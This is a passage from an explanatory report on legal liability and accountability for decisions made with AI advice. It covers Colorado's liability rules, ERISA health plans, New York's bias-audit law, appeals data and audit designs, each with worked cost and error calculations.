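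The agency theory is strongest when employers let the software reject people by itself. A supplier whose tool only ranks applicants could argue that its customers delegated nothing to it. That argument would be weak against claims from the 290 people in the earlier hiring example whose applications nobody read, but stronger against claims from the three whom the recruiter interviewed.

### How Colorado divides the fault

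Colorado's new act, as passed by the General Assembly, allows both the developer and the deployer of a tool to be held liable under the state's own discrimination laws if the tool materially influenced a discriminatory decision. The court divides fault between them according to how much each contributed. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to.

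The act also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination, as long as the deployer used the tool as intended. Without this rule, a large supplier could require every employer to reimburse it and would then have less reason to test its product. Both companies can still buy insurance.

Suppose a court awards an applicant $100,000 and finds the developer 70% at fault and the employer 30%. If each owes only its own share and the developer is bankrupt, she collects $30,000. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full amount from either company. The EU's directive requires this for companies liable for the same damage, but Colorado's act does not add it where existing law lacks it. The act also creates no new right to sue, so it would not help Rosa, whose refusal had nothing to do with discrimination.

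Dividing fault can also hurt victims if jurors blame the software. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to assign fault for accidents involving generative AI, and 36% assigned some to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't bear legal fault and had them divide it again. Those who had blamed the AI moved some of its share to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on the measure. In many states, any fault assigned to victims reduces their compensation.

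Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect victims when one defendant is bankrupt, but it could also leave an individual user paying for harm that was mostly the deployer's fault.

### Employer health plans

Patients who get health insurance through an American employer have particularly weak remedies. ERISA, a federal law from 1974, governs most of these plans and overrides much of the state law that might otherwise apply. A patient who successfully challenges a refusal of coverage can usually get the treatment or its cost, but no compensation for harm caused by the delay.

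Wrong refusals cost a health plan little when patients who successfully challenge them recover only the price of the treatment. Suppose a plan wrongly refuses 100 patients a $20,000 treatment, and ten challenge the refusal and win. The plan pays the $200,000 it already owed those ten and keeps $1.8 million, minus legal costs. Even if software like nH Predict caused all 100 refusals, the plan would have little financial reason to fix it.

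Monahan reviews a proposal by the law professor Jennifer Oliva to regulate the software instead of the plans. Companies that sell coverage algorithms would have to prove to a state office that the algorithms work before selling them, and monitor them afterwards. Patients could sue over violations. Oliva argues that ERISA would not override such a law, because it would be a general product rule like those that already apply to other things health plans buy, but she concedes that courts might disagree. Even then, she argues, states could regulate software used by many other plans, including Medicare Advantage, leaving a gap only for plans that employers fund themselves.

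### Should the deployer always pay?

One possible reform is to make deployers strictly liable, so that they would have to compensate people for every wrong decision they made with AI advice, even if nobody had been careless. A hospital would then pay $1 million for a missed bleed whether its radiologist had agreed or disagreed with the AI, so it would no longer have a reason to prefer that its radiologists agree. It would also have a reason to give them more time. If, each year, longer checks cost $3 million and prevented four missed bleeds, the hospital would save a net $1 million.

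But a rule that made hospitals pay regardless of negligence could discourage them from using good systems if it applied only to decisions made with AI. Suppose a hospital's radiologists miss 20 bleeds a year without AI and 12 with it, every patient sues, and each successful claim costs $1 million. Without AI, the hospital is liable only for negligence and loses 56% of the cases, which costs it $11.2 million. With AI, it pays for all 12, or $12 million. It would save $800,000 by dropping the AI, and eight more patients would suffer brain damage. The rule would avoid this only if it also covered decisions made without AI.

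Strict liability also does little if people rarely claim compensation. Someone wrongly refused a small loan may never find out that the decision was wrong, and a rejected job applicant can seldom prove that she was the best candidate. A regulator can fine a company without waiting for individual lawsuits, as the Dutch authority did with Uber, but a fine does not compensate the people harmed.

### Should the law protect reviewers who explain their disagreement?

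Another reform would protect reviewers from personal blame if they recorded a good reason for rejecting advice. Indirect evidence suggests that jurors value signs of independent judgement. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with 282 mock jurors, in which a radiologist wrongly dismissed an AI warning about a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that he had failed in his duty if he had looked at the scan only once, after the warning. This fell to 53% if he had also read it before seeing the AI's result. The experiment can't show whether jurors were more lenient because he read the scan twice or because he formed his own opinion first.

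A hospital could therefore reduce the legal risk of disagreement by having its radiologists read every scan twice, although this takes time. Recording a reason for disagreeing might have a similar effect, but this experiment did not test that.

The protection should remove only the extra penalty for disagreeing with the AI. In the $1 million example, the amount the radiologist could expect to pay for rejecting a correct warning would fall from about $750,000 to $560,000, the same as without AI. If giving a written reason meant she paid nothing, she could dismiss warnings carelessly and protect herself with a stock phrase. To qualify, she should have to write down the evidence she relied on before anyone knows the outcome. She should get the same protection for a well-reasoned decision to follow the advice, because otherwise disagreeing would become the safe choice.

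Even if no radiologist could be sued, the hospital would still have to compensate the patient. Under negligence law, it would probably lose more often when its radiologists had rejected the AI's correct warnings than when they had accepted its wrong all-clears, so its managers might keep pressing them to follow the AI. Strict liability would remove that incentive because the hospital would pay the same amount for either mistake.

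## Which accountability mechanisms keep advice from becoming the decision?

Lawsuits come after the harm, and most people who get a wrong decision never sue. Other accountability mechanisms can act earlier, but they keep advice from becoming the decision only if they address a reason reviewers follow wrong advice. The reason may be a default on the screen, misplaced trust in the machine, the burden of disagreeing, lack of time, lost skill, or an employer that gains when its staff agree with the machine. Some well-known mechanisms address none of these.

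### Assessment before use

An impact assessment is a written study of how a system may affect people. An organisation can change its plans more easily before it adopts the system, because it has not yet cut posts or thrown away the old forms. In the earlier example, a quota of 24 files a day left the caseworker no time to reject any recommendations. An assessor could have calculated this before the office set the quota.

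*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a fuller version for American federal agencies, which have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI. An agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" on every system it relies on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would state whether the system advises or decides, which outputs a person reviews, and whether reviewers use their discretion in practice. People who challenge a decision in court could point to gaps in the dossier.

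Nobody can know how reviewers will use their discretion until they have worked with the system, so one assessment is not enough. Caputo would require an agency to revise the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects whenever an update materially changes outcomes, the factors behind them or the treatment of particular groups. The agency would set some thresholds in advance. In the invented heating-subsidy case, the rise in refusals would have crossed any sensible threshold. A new cut-off caused part of that rise, so the rule should cover changes to settings as well as to the model.

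Caputo also proposes that if an agency's systems have passed independent audits, courts should presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable unless a challenger finds a specific flaw. This would give agencies a reason to test their software. But an agency whose software tested well could earn the presumption even if its staff approved every recommendation, so auditors would have to test the reviewers too.

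### Logs of what the reviewer saw and did

A log is mainly useful as evidence for the other accountability mechanisms, most of which fail without one. It does not make anyone review more carefully, and a log that singles out overrides, as Poland's did, can discourage disagreement. A fairer log records acceptances in the same detail as overrides, including which documents the reviewer opened and how long the review took.

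### Random audits of agreement

Caputo suggests auditing a random sample of officials' responses to AI recommendations. An official's review is probably not meaningful if she approves recommendations faster than she could have checked them, never rejects one, or seems to reject them at random. For the highest-stakes decisions, officials would also have to give their own reasons instead of just approving or rejecting the output.

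A reviewer who accepts every recommendation in a short run may still be reviewing carefully. Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong and a careful reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, so she rejects 5% overall. The chance that she rejects none of *n* recommendations is 0.95 to the power *n*, which is 36% for 20 files, just under 5% for 60 and less than 1% for 100. An auditor who took a lack of rejections as a sign of careless review, and checked only 20 of her files, would wrongly suspect her more than a third of the time.

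If a whole team approves files faster than anyone could properly review them, the quota is a more likely cause than carelessness, and the auditor should question the manager who set it. Otherwise, clerks can be penalized both for disagreeing with the AI's recommendations and for agreeing with them.

These audits can detect rubber-stamping, but the evidence that they prevent it is weaker. In the cockpit experiments described earlier, holding pilots more accountable did not significantly improve their performance.

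Staff who know that someone is counting their overrides may also start to disagree for show. They would probably do so where a mistake is unlikely to have consequences for them, for example by refusing an applicant who never complains. This is a good objection to rewarding a high override rate, but a weaker one to an audit in which a colleague reassesses the overridden cases without seeing the recommendation or the decision. Reassessing the 20 overrides in each of the two offices compared earlier would show which office was correcting errors, even if the colleague made a few mistakes. The audit should also include accepted recommendations, because most uncorrected errors are among them.

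### Independent audit and New York's hiring law

An outside auditor has less reason than the deployer to find no problems. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which *Null Compliance* (2024) describes as the world's first law requiring published bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer may use an automated tool in hiring or promotion only if an outside auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

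The audit required by Local Law 144 compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's "impact ratio" is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

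If a tool scores applicants, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Recruiters may use the scores differently. Suppose 150 men and 150 women apply, 75 of each score above the median, and the recruiter reads only about the top ten applicants. The impact ratio is 1, but all ten could be men.

Missing data can also hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. It also selects 5 of 40 applicants whose sex the employer did not record. If all 40 were women, the tool selected 50 of 140 women, and the true ratio is 0.71. Gerchick and colleagues found that the ratios for many audited tools could fall below 0.8 after accounting for missing data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave much to the auditor, including how to get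 access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

Few employers have published audits or notices. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports and 12 notices. After hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits by November 2024. Those audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies had applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening, according to an industry report. The city has no public collection of the audits, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which made it harder to see whether a tool had got worse.

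This doesn't prove that the other companies are breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. *Null Compliance* calls this situation "null compliance". According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, the law applies only when a tool plays a predominant role in the decision, so an employer can avoid it by ensuring that human managers play that role. State lawmakers have proposed bills to close this gap. For now, an employer whose recruiters approve whatever the software suggests has an incentive to say that the recruiters make the decisions.

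Employers may also have withheld bad results. Consumer Reports notes that most published audits showed acceptable ratios, and that the researchers suspected employers of publishing selectively. A company's lawyers might consider it safer to break the audit law than to publish evidence for a discrimination suit.

Even perfect compliance would not stop advice from becoming the decision, because these audits test the tool and not the people who use it. A tool with an impact ratio of 1 may still rank applicants badly within each group, and recruiters may still follow it every time. Better tools reduce the harm from excessive reliance, but to reduce the reliance, the auditor would have to plant errors in the recommendations and report how many the recruiters caught.

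### Incident reporting

A reviewer who catches an error usually corrects one file and moves on. If she has to report it, the deployer can look for other people affected by the same error, and the developer can keep it out of the next version's training data.

Reporting faults can make up for poor review. Suppose a fault affects 20 people and each of their reviewers has an 18% chance of noticing it, the error-catch rate of the better office. The chance that at least one reviewer notices is 1 − 0.82²⁰, or about 98%, so with reporting all 20 people probably get a correction, compared with an average of 3.6 without it. The calculation assumes that the reviewers' chances are independent, which they aren't if the screen hides the fault from everyone.

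Incident reporting works poorly if staff expect blame. A caseworker who realises that she approved ten wrong refusals last month must be able to say so without damaging her own record. Many wrong decisions also go unnoticed. People notice when an autopilot fails, but a wrongly rejected job applicant gets only a rejection email. Incident reporting therefore needs random checks to find errors that nobody has noticed.

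### Contestation

An appeal has a second person review the case, ideally one who hasn't seen the recommendation. American health insurance shows how much appeals can correct. Insurers often require "prior authorisation", meaning they must approve a treatment before they will cover it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, gives figures for the private Medicare plans involved in the nH Predict dispute.

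In 2024 these insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials (about 470,000), and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those (about 380,000). No one appealed the other 3.6 million denials.

If one in five of those 3.6 million denials was wrong, about 730,000 errors remained, nearly twice as many as appeals corrected. If more than about one in ten was wrong, most errors remained. Even if every appeal had succeeded, 88.5% of denials would have stood. A high reversal rate shows appeals are worth making, but appeals can correct only the denials that people contest.

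Nobody knows what share of denials are wrong. KFF points out that an insurer may overturn a denial because the original request lacked documents, so the reviewer may have been right to refuse it at first. The figures also cover all denials, whether or not software advised on them, so they measure how well appeals work but are weak evidence about AI.

Newer figures suggest that the design of the appeal matters. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that, among the largest insurers in 2025, private Medicare plans overturned 67% of appealed denials of non-urgent requests, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. If a private Medicare plan upholds a denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The other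 two markets have no such automatic step. Federal inspectors have suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare plans consider the first appeal more carefully. This is plausible, but the markets differ in many other ways.

Most insurers published only percentages for 2025, because the rules made counts optional. An insurer that reports no successful appeals may have rejected every appeal or received none.

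An independent body could reassess a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points. These reviews would also give insurers a reason to care about patients who are too ill to appeal.

People also need specific reasons for a decision so that they can contest it. In a comment on Colorado's rules published by Contestability, Thornhill describes an applicant whose employer recorded four months of relevant experience when the job required twelve. If the notice gives both numbers, she can dispute the record or how the employer applied the requirement, but she has nothing to check if it mentions only "employment information". Thornhill also wants protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending. This would matter to a patient who has to leave a nursing home before winning an appeal.

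### The person judged

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that research on human oversight focuses too much on the professional who operates the system. Much of it examines whether a judge, doctor or recruiter exercises sound judgement. Ji thinks it matters more whether the person affected can still understand, question and reshape the decision.

The argument builds on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's account of big decisions, which transform a person's life and are often impossible to undo. Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes "opting", in which a person faces such a decision as her own, from "drifting", in which she enters a new life through inertia or procedure. Ji's "illusion of opting" occurs when a person still appears to have a choice, but an AI system has weakened her ability to make it. For example, she may accept a recommended career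 from a long list without seeing how the system determined which futures looked realistic.

Ji also finds appeals and similar remedies too narrow, because they usually begin after an institution has fixed the goal. They tell people how to get a favourable classification but don't let them question the categories. A skilled clerk with enough time might have given a Polish jobseeker the right profile out of the three, but he still couldn't have objected that none of them fitted him, or that he wanted a different kind of work from the one the office had in mind.

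Ji draws three requirements from this. AI systems should disclose what prediction can't settle, and their guidance should fit people's circumstances. When an AI-guided path fails, someone should acknowledge the alternatives it closed off and repair the loss. For example, a jobseeker who missed a year of training because of a wrong profile would need a place on the next course as well as a corrected profile.

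Ji's argument is philosophical and offers no way to measure whether a deployer has met these requirements. It also applies better to careers than to a missed brain bleed, where the patient wants the right diagnosis and doesn't want to reshape the decision. Many affected people can't contest anything, so they depend on a competent operator. But Ji is right that an office could score well on every measure of its reviewers while the people it judges have no say, so an audit should include interviews with some of those people.

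### Inspection by regulators

A regulator can demand records that an applicant will never see and penalize the employer if those records show that human review of the AI's recommendations is a formality. The risk of a penalty can weaken the employer's incentive to have staff agree with the AI, but only if the regulator investigates.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, New York City's law on AI hiring tools. It told the city council that it had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources from the administration that passed the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the department had received no complaints by September 2024. This is weak evidence of compliance, since applicants often don't know that software screened them. In December 2025 the state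 comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller criticised its handling of complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate.

The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more money, more staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission and favours enforcement. It is unclear whether hiring tools will be a priority. Auditors who can only recommend changes have even less influence. City & State (2026) reports that by August the city had only partly carried out state auditors' 2023 recommendations on its own use of AI.

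European regulators plan to examine automated decisions in recruitment without waiting for complaints. In November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) chose this topic for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action. National authorities will look at tools that screen candidates, and at whether employers respect the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access to information. The authorities will work nationally and then combine their results, as in the earlier actions described in the EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Framework*.

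Authorities join voluntarily, so an employer's chance of an inspection will depend on its country. The focus on "solely" automated decisions could also let many employers off if inspectors accept that a recruiter made the final choice. Inspectors should ask how many rejected applications anyone opened. Nobody opened those of the 290 people in the earlier hiring example, so the employer would find it hard to claim that a person had rejected them. The action could produce the first comparable figures on this from several countries.

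### Permission that expires

Organisations tend to stick with defaults too. Once a system is running, it stays in use unless someone decides to remove it, and that person has to explain the disruption. If permission to use the system expires after a year, someone also has to decide to keep it.

Renewal of permission to use the system should depend on evidence about the reviewers, such as the share of errors they catch and the time they have for each case. The office should also show that it can still work without the system, for example by deciding a week's cases unaided. Otherwise the threat to withdraw permission isn't credible, because everyone knows the office would have to close.

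Local Law 144 has a limited form of expiry, since an employer may not use a tool if its last audit is more than a year old. New York's experience suggests that a deadline achieves little without a pass mark or effective enforcement. The body that renews permission could also come to approve every application, just like the reviewers it is supposed to check. It should therefore publish its refusals and the conditions it sets, and its budget should not depend on the system.

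### Is this worth the cost?

Auditing low-stakes advice is often not worth the cost. Suppose software chooses which of several leaflets to send to 10,000 people a year, 5% of its choices are wrong, and each mistake costs someone €2 worth of trouble. The total harm is €1,000 a year. Auditing 200 choices at ten minutes each takes 33 hours, which costs about €1,300 at €40 an hour, more than the audit would save even if it prevented every mistake that year.

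If the same number of recommendations concern benefits and a wrong decision costs the applicant €2,000, the total harm is €1 million. Auditing 200 files at an hour each costs €8,000, so the audit breaks even if it prevents four wrong decisions. Caputo also scales the duties to the stakes, requiring extensive records from a system that recommends denying disability benefits but not from one that sorts incoming mail. Somebody should still check what the mail contains, because people may miss deadlines if the software puts appeals at the bottom of the pile.

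### Matching mechanisms to causes

| Mechanism | What it acts on | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before use | Quotas, screen defaults and loss of the old procedure | Little, and it needs someone who can refuse approval |
| Logs | Nothing directly, but other checks need them | Poland's log of changes discouraged disagreement |
| Random audits of agreement | Misplaced trust and hurried review | Can detect both, with weak evidence of prevention |
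| External audit of the tool | Errors in the advice, not reliance on it | Few published audits under Local Law 144 |
| External tests of reviewers | Misplaced trust and lost skill | Planted errors measure both, but measuring is not a cure |
| Incident reporting | Repeated errors, including those that retraining copies | Mainly reasoning, not experiments |
| Contestation | Errors in contested cases, and the employer's interest if outsiders decide | Many reversals but few appeals in KFF's figures |
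| Inspection | The employer's gain from agreement | Uber stopped its violations, but New York's enforcement was weak |
| Expiring permission | The organisation's dependence on the system | An annual deadline achieved little in New York |

A reviewer gets more time only if a manager provides it. The mechanisms in the table can't do that by themselves, but they can make it harder for the manager to avoid.

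A benefits office that handles 12,000 applications a year could start with the following set:

- Before adoption, the director signs a statement of what the software is for and how many recommendations a day the quota leaves time to reject.
- The software logs acceptances and overrides in the same detail.
- Each month, a caseworker reassesses 20 randomly chosen refusals without seeing the recommendation or the decision. A quality officer also plants four wrong recommendations and stops them before they affect anyone.
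- A refused applicant can get a fresh assessment from someone who has not seen the score. If it reveals a fault, the quality officer searches the log for other people affected.
- Permission to use the software ends after a year unless an outside body renews it on the basis of these results. Staff spend one week of that year deciding cases without it.

The reassessments take 240 hours a year at an hour each, and the planted errors take perhaps 60. The week without software adds about 150 hours if each of its 230 files takes 40 minutes longer. The total is 450 hours, roughly a quarter of a full-time post, not counting the fresh assessments. Replacing a one-hour assessment with a 20-minute look at a recommendation saves up to 8,000 hours a year, so these checks would use about 6% of the saving. If the office has time for only one of them, it should choose the monthly reassessment, because it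 can find wrong refusals that neither the caseworker nor the applicant has noticed.
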